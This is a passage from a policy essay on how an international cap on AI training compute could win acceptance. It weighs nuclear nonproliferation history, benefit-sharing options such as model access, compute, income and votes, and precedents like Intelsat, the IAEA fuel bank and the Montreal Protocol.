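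Together, the four states did more to defeat the rule than to get around it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group works by consensus, so a few objections blocked the ban. Its members turned instead to criteria based on a buyer's conduct, such as whether it belonged to the NPT and accepted thorough inspections. Boese, in *U.S. Joins Others Seeking Nuclear Export Criteria*, describes the American version, which would have let exporters supply only complete "black box" plants that hid their technology from the buyer. Canada and South Africa objected to that version as well.

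Argentina was also concerned about the proposed restrictions. U.S. Embassy Buenos Aires' *Argentina Shares Concerns Over Proposed Nsg Restrictions* (2008) quotes the country's deputy foreign minister as saying "We don't want to be receivers of a technology we don't manage." The suppliers finally agreed on criteria in 2011. Because the original ban failed, nobody knows whether Canada, Australia or South Africa would have built plants if they had expected it to succeed.

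### States that accepted the lower rank

Far more states accepted nuclear limits than built weapons to escape them. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* counts 190 signatories. Most had no weapons program to give up, so the countries that had one are more informative.

South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to abandon a weapons program and the purchase of a French reprocessing plant. Its security depended on American troops, so Washington could threaten to withdraw them or offer to keep them there. Taiwan stopped its weapons program under similar pressure. Argentina and Brazil ended their rivalry after returning to civilian government, agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities and joined the treaty in the 1990s. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory and joined as non-nuclear states.

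South Africa is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that a state that has built nuclear weapons will insist on higher status. It dismantled its six bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. It had built them too late to qualify as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, but it gave them up because the war in Angola had ended, the Soviet threat had collapsed and the government was preparing to end apartheid.

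Reprocessing offers a comparison with the failed proposal of 2004. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership* credits American policy for the decisions of Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Italy, Sweden and West Germany to end their civilian reprocessing programs after the late 1970s. The United States had by then stopped its own commercial reprocessing, so it was asking others to do the same. In 2006 it asked user nations to give up reprocessing while planning to resume its own. The contrast suggests that American restraint may have helped persuade the six countries, but reprocessing was also expensive, and cheap uranium gave governments a separate reason to stop.

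### What Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu studied the NPT's effect across all countries in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and found that membership substantially lowered the chance that a state would pursue nuclear weapons. Simply comparing members with non-members would have exaggerated the effect, because governments that never wanted the bomb were the readiest to join. Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore compared members with non-members that were about equally willing to accept treaty commitments, and estimated that willingness from states' treaty decisions.

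Other researchers have reached less consistent results. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed 13 quantitative studies. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant link. CSIS questions whether statistics can show if the treaty reduces proliferation, because almost every state has joined, leaving few non-members for comparison, and because a government's private plans affect both whether it joins and whether it builds nuclear weapons.

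The treaty may work partly by giving members information. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* summarises Fuhrmann and Lupu's argument that it reduces uncertainty about what other states are doing and gives states more to lose by cheating. No country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. This is encouraging for a compute cap with good inspections, but the estimate concerns what states do after they join, so it can't show whether an approaching treaty makes some of them build first.

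### Conditions that went with hedging and with acceptance

Existing capability is the most consistent difference between the states that acted and those that didn't. France and China had weapons laboratories and test sites, India had already tested a device, and Argentina had an idle plant. No country in these cases started a program from nothing because a rule was coming. An approaching compute cap would therefore be more likely to speed up programs in countries such as South Korea or the UAE than to create new ones elsewhere.

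The clarity of the deadline also mattered. France and China could see roughly when testing would end and knew what they wanted to finish before then. The 2004 proposal left both the date and the required plant size unclear, and three of the four states responded with inquiries, objections and statements of intent.

States protected by a nuclear-armed ally often accepted the freeze. Singh complains that American or other nuclear guarantees covered most of the world but not southern Asia or Africa. Japan, South Korea and Australia had American protection and joined the NPT, while India sought guarantees in the 1960s and found none. Sweden and South Africa gave up their programs without a formal guarantee, but neither faced a nuclear-armed rival on its border at the time. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a nuclear guarantee would be dependable access to foreign models and chips.

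States also behaved differently depending on whether they could change the rule. Canada objected in a group that needed its consent, won, and had no urgent reason to build. India blocked the test ban at the negotiating conference in Geneva in August 1996, but other governments took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it despite India's vote against it. India tested 20 months later. Its rivalry with China and Pakistan makes it impossible to say how much that defeat contributed. A compute treaty run by a council of two would leave most states closer to India's position than Canada's.

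## What could be shared with states that accept a cap

A state that can't change a compute cap may still accept it in return for something it values, which will depend on what the cap takes away. A country whose hospitals and firms use foreign models wants continued access to good models at an affordable price. Cheap subscriptions won't compensate a national laboratory for losing its research program when the cap bars it from training its next model.

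*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that leading states and companies could share: the resources used to build AI systems, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI. It adds that a say in AI governance could also be shared. The paper treats collective security as a motive for sharing, but help with defence is itself a benefit to a state under a cap.

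| Loss under a cap | Benefit that answers it | How it would arrive | Who would pay | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the best models | Model access | Apps, remote connections or downloadable models | Developers, or governments that subsidise them | The developer and its government, except for downloaded models |
| Research | Computing time | Cloud credits, a shared centre or chips | Leading states or a common fund | Whoever operates the chips |
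| Economic growth | Income | Payments from profits, taxes or shares | AI companies or taxpayers | Whoever approves each payment |
| Security | Defensive help | Warnings, software fixes or early use of a model | The state or company with the model | The same state or company |
| Status | Votes or joint ownership | Council seats or shares in a joint project | Members, through the capital they invest | Members with enough votes to change the rules |

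### Access to models

Access to an existing model is the easiest benefit to deliver. A developer can offer an app, or an application programming interface (API) that lets a country's own software send requests to a model running elsewhere. Price is the first obstacle. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which according to Dennis and colleagues was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Sending a million tokens to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and getting a million back cost about $18, or 17% of monthly economic output per person in Ethiopia. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen since, but lower prices don't help the third or so of the world's people who have no reliable internet connection.

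Developers could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft already do, or governments could subsidise use. Both methods have limits. Some leading developers were losing money when Dennis and colleagues wrote, and customers in rich countries could use a VPN to get the lower price.

Much of the access to AI that a treaty could promise may come without one. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes deliberate sharing from the spread of AI's benefits through markets. A negotiator gains nothing by offering a government what its citizens can already buy. A promise of access has value when it covers what the market does not provide, such as guaranteed access to the most capable models or a service that keeps running when the supplier's government objects.

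Chaudhuri (2026), in *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, proposed such an arrangement, a "Trusted AI Corridor", a month before the American order of June 2026. India, the United States and the companies would agree on the assurances Indian users must give before they can use models such as Claude Mythos Preview. India isn't an American treaty ally, and its past waivers for jet engines and drones needed a push from the White House. Chaudhuri sees India's market as its leverage, since New Delhi could make business harder for firms that withheld their best models.

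The corridor would lower the legal barriers to access, but the supplier could still cut access off. Chaudhuri concedes that access "is something any party can grant — or withhold." Chaudhuri also expected American allies to get access first, yet the June order cut them off along with everyone else. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) asks the G7 group of rich democracies for enforceable guarantees of lasting access to compute, data, models and platforms. A guarantee is enforceable only if the supplier loses something by breaking it. India could threaten to restrict access to its large market, but Ethiopia would need a treaty that penalized the supplier on its behalf.

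### Computing time

Under a uniform cap, researchers could still run small experiments, adapt existing models and study their safety if they had access to chips. Dennis and colleagues suggest that several states could provide this access by building a shared centre, as European governments did for particle physics at CERN, or that donors could pay for time on commercial clouds. Cloud credits suit a country whose needs change quickly, but a donor can withdraw them at short notice.

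The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published several proposals before the February 2026 AI summit in India, including one for a public infrastructure initiative modelled on India's digital payment system. Signatories would commit to open-weight models, datasets that represent more cultures, and responsible licences. India's public supercomputers could serve as the first hub, which would give partner countries computing credits and train their officials. A separate proposal would pool patents so that developers in poorer countries could use important AI techniques more easily. The related *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) has three pillars: redistribution, technology transfer, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

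UN plans for shared capacity are less definite. The UN's AI Advisory Body argued for benefit sharing in 2024, and governments agreed to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where Dennis and colleagues suggest the terms could be negotiated. A workshop at the UN-convened Internet Governance Forum (2025) set out to design a prototype for a "Global Alliance for Computational Power", modeled partly on Gavi, which helps poorer countries buy vaccines. Unlike a vaccine, which works soon after it is given, a chip is useless without electricity, engineers, data and software. Duke Deep Tech, a program at Duke University, adds that shared computing protects a country's agency only if its rules are transparent and legitimate.

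A cap would weaken one of the main objections to sharing compute. Dennis and colleagues warn that moving chips away from the leading developers might slow progress at the frontier. If a treaty has already stopped large training runs, that progress has slowed, and some of the chips used for training are free for other work. Donors would no longer give up a technical lead by sharing, though they would still forgo what paying customers might have spent.

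A modest donation of 1,000 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $31 million at 2025 prices, could give 10 million people about 13,000 tokens each per day, or several thousand words. This assumes that the chips run a model with 33 billion active parameters, the same number as South Korea's A.X K2, at 10% of their peak speed. Each token takes about 6.6 × 10¹⁰ operations, so the chips could produce about 130 billion tokens a day.

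### Income

Money is the most flexible benefit because a government can spend it on AI, schools or roads. Dennis and colleagues discuss the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal under which AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Companies may sign the promise more readily while large profits are hypothetical, but they have more reason to escape it once the profits arrive. OpenAI began with a limit on investors' returns and was reportedly planning to drop it by the time Dennis and colleagues wrote.

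Governments could instead tax AI companies and increase foreign aid, or a public fund could buy shares in the companies and pass on the dividends. However, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. A fund that already owned shares would depend less on annual votes in donors' parliaments than aid would.

Extraordinary profits are most likely if AI keeps advancing quickly, which a compute cap is meant to prevent. The Windfall Clause, or any other plan based on such profits, might therefore pay nothing to states that were promised compensation for accepting the cap. A fixed payment, or a levy on income from existing models, would be more dependable.

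### Defensive help

States that give up more capable models may worry about attackers who already have them. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing AI for cyber defence and detecting disease outbreaks. As a precedent, they note that the United States gives other governments, including China, data that helps them prevent satellite collisions. Although the data is sensitive, the United States shares it because a collision would endanger everyone's satellites.

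A supplier can often share a model's findings without sharing the model. If Mythos 5 found a flaw in software that Korean power stations use, its operator could send Seoul the fix. But the operator would still choose which software to examine, and an attacker who obtained a list of unrepaired flaws could use it. South Korea's planned cybersecurity model would let Korean officials choose what to examine, so foreign help could reduce the need for that model but probably not remove it.

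Joint safety research could also let more countries help judge the danger that justifies the cap. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines the risk that such cooperation advances AI capabilities, exposes sensitive information or gives a partner a chance to do harm. The risk varies by subject, so states could open one area of safety research to every member without opening all of them.

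### Votes and joint ownership

Sharing model access and money would not change the ranking of states. A state that objects to having second-rank status will want a share in decisions, which few states have now. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 members belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none.

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to own and run a worldwide network of communications satellites, shows how unequal partners can own a technology together. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In exchange, they earned a return on their investment, got free access to inventions and technical data, and could compete for contracts. The first agreements also ruled out regional satellite systems, so members gave up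 some freedom to build their own.

Votes in Intelsat depended on use of the satellite network, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start and never less than 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members, so the United States had to win some European support. The first agreements also obliged it to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and made regional systems easier to set up. The other members had accepted a low rank with a scheduled opportunity to improve it, and a compute treaty could offer the same.

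Sharing was easier to arrange for satellites than it would be for AI. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but their technology was too far behind. The United States wanted partners for its contest with the Soviet Union, and the network needed ground stations in other countries. A leading AI company can serve most of the world without asking foreign governments to host anything.

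Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a self-described work in progress, applies the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would include the United States, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, enough to make ordinary decisions. Releasing an AI model's weights would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

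States outside the project that agreed to stop training frontier models would get cheap but restricted API access, trade in AI products and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share 10% of the project's equity, half of it divided equally between countries and half by population. If every country qualified, India would hold about 0.9% and Switzerland about 0.03%. If the project paid out $500 billion in a year, India would receive about $4.5 billion, or $3 a person. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would get a board seat, so these free shares would not give India one.

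The project would also train models perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. It would therefore be an exemption from a cap, shared among its owners. A dividend would do little to reassure a state that wanted a halt because it feared such models. Negotiators could instead apply the ownership rules only to existing models and data centres.

### Two packages of benefits

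*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) makes benefit sharing one of three linked commitments. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits, and coordinate export controls so that outsiders could not undercut them. The states that gained most from AI would have to contribute. Recipients would help write the terms and could choose from subsidised models, support in adapting them, computing capacity reserved for running them, training for their specialists, and cash.

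The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, by Scher and colleagues, is much briefer. It offers chips and infrastructure for permitted purposes, and possibly a pool of resources, which would address the loss of use and part of the loss of research. It leaves out income and status, and it doesn't specify how much would be shared or who would pay. The council of two could also change which purposes are permitted. Scher and colleagues wrote the draft mainly to prevent a catastrophe, which may explain its brevity, but a government in Seoul or New Delhi would be accepting definite losses without knowing what it would get in return.

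Earlier treaty proposals were often more balanced, and the review by Scholefield and colleagues cites several that combine safety measures with joint research, development or benefit sharing. O'Keefe's list is still the more useful starting point for a cap, because states with different losses could choose different compensation from it. But O'Keefe admits that some countries in the Global South think similar promises in nuclear agreements fell short.

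### Sharing without spreading the capability

O'Keefe warns that a state might accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep both. The 1,000 chips in the earlier example could then seriously undermine a cap, because at 40% of peak speed they could train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. Nobody could take back the skills the state's engineers had learned, so sharing skills is even harder to reverse.

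Remote access avoids this problem because the supplier keeps everything of lasting value, but the recipient then depends on the supplier. Dennis and colleagues describe how an initially fair arrangement could become coercive. Once public services rely on a foreign model, the supplier's government can threaten to withdraw it unless the recipient changes an unrelated policy. Most of the features that keep a benefit from undermining the cap also expose the recipient to this kind of pressure.

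One compromise is to rent chips to states that accept a cap. CNAS published a commentary in 2025 that recommended renting AI chips to China instead of selling them, and the same reasoning applies here. The recipient can do real research, and the operator can end the lease if the work breaks the rules, though it could also do so over a trade dispute.

Another compromise is to supply computing for inference only, so the recipient may run trained models but not train new ones. Cloud companies could check this by classifying the work on their chips. Future chips might enforce the restriction themselves, although Dennis and colleagues say the hardware methods need much more research. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any group of more than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, so inspectors would already be there.

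Chips donated for running models could also help train them, however. If they only generated text, the same 1,000 chips could produce 10 trillion tokens in about 76 days, which is roughly as much synthetic data as the developers of the Emirati K2-Horizon models used. Reinforcement learning also begins with a model writing answers, and the recipient could do that step on the donated chips, then send the results elsewhere for training. Dennis and colleagues note that extra computing during use makes some models better at mathematics and reasoning, so a large enough donation would raise capability without any training. The monitoring would also be politically difficult, because a government that wanted independence would have to let foreigners see what it did with its computers.

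A supplier could also host its model in a data centre in the recipient's country. This would keep sensitive data under local law and let the service keep running if an international cable were cut. But thieves or the host government might then be able to take the weights, and if the supplier encrypted them and kept the key, it could still shut the service down. Forethought's 2026 note proposes encrypting the project's weights and splitting them between the nine founding members, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could use them. Every founder would also have access to switches that disable the data centres. The founders would depend less on the United States, but other countries would not have keys or switches.

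A treaty could protect those countries by requiring a supplier to give a neutral body the weights of an older model as collateral. The body would publish the weights if the supplier cut off a newer model without cause. Recipients would then have a worse model but not lose service entirely, and publication would do limited damage to the cap if many similar models were already public. The weak point is that a government that stops exports for security reasons will say it has cause, as Washington did in June 2026, and someone else would have to judge that claim.

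### Chinese and American offers that need no cap

Governments can already get some of these benefits without accepting any limit. On 13 September 2026, at the BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi Jinping said China would lead an open-source AI community to help members build and use large language models, and he proposed a common cloud platform. The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem* reports that in July Xi had promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. Averaged across some 130 developing countries, that is fewer than eight places per country each year.

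China's open-weight models are worth more than the training places, because Beijing can't withdraw a copy that a developer has downloaded. According to ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026), China has also founded a World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, and 29 countries, including Brazil and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in July. Membership offers some status as well as technology.

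The summit's joint declaration didn't mention Xi's community or his cloud platform. ETV Bharat says this suggests India and the UAE have not fully embraced his vision. But it also dates the declaration to the day before his speech, so the omission is weak evidence of their views. China will chair BRICS in 2027 and could present the plan again. Chaudhuri gives a firmer reason for Indian caution, arguing that using closed Chinese models to find flaws in Indian systems would be close to reckless for a country with a disputed, militarised border with China.

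The American offer is commercial. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI packages, from chips and cloud services to models and applications. An analyst writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the aim is to make American technology the global standard. American export finance for AI had previously been small, totaling nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023. The packages would compensate a capped state for the loss of use and some of the loss of growth, but the buyer pays for them, and American export law still applies to the chips and models.

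These offers affect what a cap's sponsors would have to pay. A state should accept a cap if

B + K ≥ L + R

Here B is the value of the benefits the state would receive, K is the value of its gain in safety, L is its loss under the cap, and R is the value of any outside offer it would lose by signing. If L is $10 billion, K is $4 billion and no outside offer is at stake, benefits worth $6 billion would be enough. If the state would also lose a Chinese or American offer worth $3 billion by signing, the benefits would have to be worth $9 billion.

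An outside offer adds to R only if a state would have to give it up by signing. If Beijing kept its courses open to states that signed, the courses would add nothing to R. Neither would models that anyone can already download and may keep using. Future, more capable open models could add to R if China stayed outside the cap, because a state that signed might have to give them up. If the cap covered China too, nobody could get those models, even by refusing to sign.

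The sponsors could also offer smaller benefits if they made staying outside the agreement worse. If losing access to members' chips, as under Scher and colleagues' draft, cost a state $5 billion, R would be minus 5 and benefits worth only $1 billion would be enough. Dennis and colleagues call it coercion when leading states restrict trade that would have happened anyway and then ease the restrictions in return for consent. Such pressure could win signatures with few benefits, but a government that signed because of it would have little reason to help enforce the cap.

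As long as Washington and Beijing compete for customers, neither can easily attach a cap to its offer. A state that disliked an American condition could turn to China, whose aid, O'Keefe warned in 2024, might come with fewer rules. If both countries signed a cap, they could set the same condition, but they are not close to signing one. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown on the weekend of Xi's offer. Hsiao adds that Dario Amodei, who had proposed slowing down, concedes that a verifiable limit between the two countries may be out of reach.

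### States with large programs and states with none

South Korea would gain little from subsidised subscriptions, since its companies can afford them. It would care more about chips, access to published research and permission to upgrade its existing models. Such permission may be worth more than money, since even Switzerland's 2026 upgrade of Apertus would have broken the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Exempting language and safety upgrades would cost the leading states almost no money, but it would make them less certain that the cap was holding, because inspectors would have to check that an upgrade meant to improve a model's Romansh didn't also improve its ability to break into computers.

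Votes matter most to states like South Korea, which would give up a real chance to compete and could use a seat to protect its chip industry. Shared benefits might persuade South Korea to build a smaller program than it otherwise would, but it probably wouldn't close its existing one while it doubted that its access to foreign AI would last.

Ethiopia has no frontier program, so a training cap would change little for it at first. It would benefit most from electricity and internet connections, cheap models that work in its languages, and money. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with infrastructure and with applications for health or farming, partly because these are unlikely to spread dangerous capabilities. A large shared cluster would be less useful until the country had more specialists to run it. A single vote on the cap's terms might do little for Ethiopia, but votes shared by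 a regional group could protect all its members from later changes to those terms.

India would want things from both lists. It has model developers who need chips and room for larger training runs, and hundreds of millions of people who can use AI only if the price is low. Its market gives it more bargaining power than Ethiopia has, but it lacks South Korea's place in the chip supply chain. Cheap access alone would satisfy Indian users but would not meet the developers' needs.

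The leading states could provide the benefits that matter to states with no program mostly by spending money, and doing so wouldn't weaken a cap. South Korea and India, whose programs could do the most to undermine a cap, would be the hardest to compensate because they would ask for chips, research and votes, which the leading states have more reason to withhold.

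## What earlier treaties show about keeping promises of benefits

A country that stops training large models loses much of its power to punish a broken promise. Before it signs, the leading states want its consent and will offer chips or model access to get it. A few years later its engineers have found other work and its chips are old, so the leading states lose little if they stop providing these benefits. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides could gain from a deal, but one refuses because it expects the other to break the agreement later.

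### When the leading states would stop paying

Suppose the benefits cost the leading states b a year. If they stop paying, the other state leaves the cap and takes T years to rebuild its program. From then on, its training costs them h a year in lost safety or lost business. They discount future money at a rate of r a year. Paying for ever costs b/r in today's money, while stopping costs h/r, reduced by T years of discounting. They have a reason to keep paying only if

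b ≤ h / (1 + r)ᵀ

With illustrative values of $1 billion for b, $1.5 billion for h and 10% for r, the right-hand side would be $1.02 billion if the state could restart in four years, just enough for the leading states to keep paying. At five years it would be $0.93 billion, and they would do better to stop. Governments that face elections may discount the future more heavily. At 25% a year, they would stop if a restart took two years or more.

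A state's ability to restart its program quickly is its best protection, but it is also what other members fear, which makes a cap awkward to design. A deposit that the leading states would forfeit if they stopped the promised benefits could partly replace that ability. If a restart took ten years, stopping the benefits would save the leading states $10 billion in today's money and cost them $5.8 billion. A deposit of $4.2 billion would cover the difference.

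Ukraine's disarmament shows the difference between an exchange and a promise. In January 1994, Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months, while Russia sent reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Either side could stop if the other did. In December 1994, Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom also promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014. The last warheads had left in 1996, so Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. Even before then, the warheads had given Ukraine less bargaining power than their number suggests, because Moscow controlled the launch codes.

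### Aid under Article IV

The IAEA's technical cooperation program is the main channel for the exchange of technology promised in Article IV of the NPT. According to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025), the program had €135.4 million that year and €1.11 billion over the ten years to 2024. The IAEA says it supported 151 countries and territories in 2024, which works out to about €900,000 each. Health and nutrition was the largest area, followed by food and agriculture.

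*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies meant to inform AI agreements, finds that security treaties use such benefits to attract members. It also cites the chemical weapons agency's support for peaceful chemistry. Money on the IAEA's scale can matter a great deal to a small country's cancer clinics, but it probably did not decide whether a country with a serious weapons option gave it up, since one large nuclear power station costs several billion euros.

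The program is limited more by the modest target its members set than by broken pledges. Its core fund depends on voluntary contributions, yet it received 95% of its €96 million target in 2024. The United States and China each paid almost 99% of their shares. Fifty of the 177 member states paid nothing, but most of them had very small shares, and Spain alone accounted for about two-fifths of the shortfall. Donors' extra gifts are less steady. They came to €12 million in 2019, €44 million in 2020 and €23 million in 2021.

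Recipients complain about the money and the rules. In May 2026, the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* asked for a higher funding target and predictable financing, so that the IAEA could carry out projects that still have no funds. It also objected to export controls set by a limited group of suppliers and to the use of safety and security measures as a pretext for refusing technology. The European Union, whose members and Commission gave more than €26 million in 2025, wants clearer evidence of what the projects achieve. According to the Stimson Center's *The Role of the IAEA in Balancing Security and Development Priorities*, some governments in the Global South have distanced themselves from the agency because they see it as a nuclear watchdog that does little to help them develop.

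The Non-Aligned Movement also complains that some nuclear-weapon states supply nuclear material and expertise to countries outside the NPT. In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that a buyer must accept inspections at all its nuclear sites, which gave India access to foreign reactors and fuel without joining the treaty. An AI treaty could easily provoke the same complaint. If the sponsors of a compute cap sold a country that had refused to sign the same chips they sold to signatories, every signatory would have reason to ask what it had gained by signing.

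### Whether nuclear aid spread the bomb

Suppliers have their own reason to hold back, because they fear that peaceful nuclear help makes weapons easier to build. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested this with more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons program and to build a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk, and Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear aid is "proliferation-proof".

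His 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, describes an earlier version of the test. He counted the agreements each country had accumulated by each year and estimated whether countries with more of them started weapons programs sooner. They did, even after he controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, NPT membership and transfers of the most sensitive technology. He gives the example of India, which made the device it tested in 1974 with help from a Canadian research reactor and American heavy water. But causation may run the other way, because a government that secretly wanted a bomb would have sought more agreements.

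Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical cooperation, the most widely available nuclear help, which earlier studies had ignored. They found that states receiving aid on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. The fuel cycle includes enrichment and reprocessing, so the finding is a reason for concern about fuel-cycle projects, but much less so about the program as a whole, which now works mostly on health and farming.

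Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached a more reassuring result. He compared countries' yearly chance of starting to pursue nuclear weapons with and without a nuclear energy program, from 1954 to 2000. The numbers of starts in brackets are calculated from his percentages.

| What counts as an energy program | Yearly chance with a program | Yearly chance without one |
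|---|---|---|
| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% (1 start) | 0.25% (14 starts) |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% (4 starts) | 0.20% (11 starts) |

The alarming difference in the second row depends on four cases and could fairly easily have arisen by chance. Miller then ran nine statistical models. Most allowed for differences such as wealth, and some also allowed for threats and alliances. None showed a significant link, and in seven the estimated effect of an energy program was to make weapons less likely. He admits that with so few cases the tests could miss a real effect. He also counts 28 countries that had energy programs and never pursued the bomb, including Japan, Sweden and Ukraine.

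His explanation is that energy programs make a country easier to watch and to punish. Reactors give intelligence agencies a site to monitor and usually bring inspectors. A country that depends on foreign fuel and parts would lose a great deal if its suppliers imposed sanctions. In 1978, the United States began requiring its customers to accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities, and other suppliers adopted the rule in 1992. Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing that civil nuclear assistance may often have hampered weapons work in developing countries.

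These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counted agreements and Miller counted power reactors. More than twenty countries signed an agreement on nuclear power without ever starting to build a power reactor, so they could have gained knowledge without becoming dependent on a supplier. Power reactors bring both knowledge and dependence. This suggests that the kind of help suppliers give matters more than the amount.

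For AI, remote access to a model and leased chips resemble reactor fuel because the supplier can cut them off, while training courses and algorithms are more like the knowledge that worried Fuhrmann. A supplier concerned about the cap will prefer to share what it can withdraw, so the recipient's supply needs protection that doesn't depend on the supplier's goodwill.

### The uranium reserve in Kazakhstan

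Nuclear fuel banks are meant to provide that protection. The IAEA owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan. A member state can buy from it if exceptional circumstances have cut off its supply and it can't get fuel from the market or another government. The buyer must have accepted full inspections, and the agency's board must have no pending question about its compliance. The agency's director general decides whether a request meets these conditions, so the buyer doesn't need the consent of the state that cut it off. The buyer pays the market price in advance, and the agency uses the money to refill the reserve.

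Donors gave $150 million to buy the uranium and run the bank for at least 20 years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered the first $50 million in 2006 on condition that governments added $100 million. The United States and the European Union gave most of the rest, and Norway, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan also contributed. The uranium arrived in late 2019, 13 years after the offer, and an AI model delivered after that long a delay would be obsolete.

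No country drew on the bank in its first five years. A reserve can be useful without being used, since it can deter a supplier from cutting off a customer, and ordinary fuel markets have mostly worked. But the bank's 90 tonnes would run one large reactor for about three years, so it could not replace a major supplier. Because Kazakhstan is landlocked, the IAEA also needed transit agreements with Russia and China to move the uranium out, so putting an asset in a third country does not remove the great powers' influence over it.

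Several governments suspected that guaranteed fuel would become an argument against letting them enrich their own. American proposals of 2004 and 2006 had linked fuel guarantees to limits on enrichment. When the IAEA's board approved the fuel bank in December 2010, nobody voted against it, but Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were among the six members that abstained. To win support, the agency stated that the arrangement would not affect any member's right to build its own fuel plants. Despite that assurance, the suspicion has persisted. In its 2026 statement, the Non-Aligned Movement defended each state's right to a complete national fuel cycle and urged caution about supply guarantees.

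South Korea might view an offer of guaranteed model access with the same suspicion, and it would be right, because a cap would require it to stop training above the limit. The fuel bank didn't require its customers to give up anything, so a small reserve that they might never need was enough. An AI reserve meant to compensate for a ban would have to be much larger and quicker to use.

### The Montreal Protocol

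The Montreal Protocol of 1987 persuaded countries to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The original text required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could make the same cuts ten years later. After the parties tightened the rules, industrial countries had to end nearly all use by 1996. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010.

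China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. They used few CFCs in the 1980s but expected to make many more refrigerators. If their two billion people had each used 0.3 kilograms a year, the total would have been 600,000 tonnes, more than half of what the world used in 1986. The treaty could not work without them, and both governments said they wanted money and technology before they would join.

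In June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund. It began with $160 million for three years and could grow by up to $80 million if more countries, mainly China and India, joined the treaty. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. This is strong evidence that the fund brought them in, because they had stated their condition beforehand and joined soon after the others met it. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, with countries that stayed outside. Chinese appliance makers could have lost export markets, so the money probably wasn't the only reason.

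The fund gives recipients more power than most aid programs do. Seven developing and seven industrial countries sit on its executive committee. If they can't reach a consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. Changes to the schedule of cuts also need majorities on both sides. Industrial countries contribute in the same proportions as they do to the United Nations budget, and all the parties agree on a new total every three years. They set $965 million for 2024 to 2026, or about $320 million a year, more than twice the size of the IAEA's program. Donors have paid in more than $4 billion since 1991, although several former Soviet states left much of their share unpaid for years.

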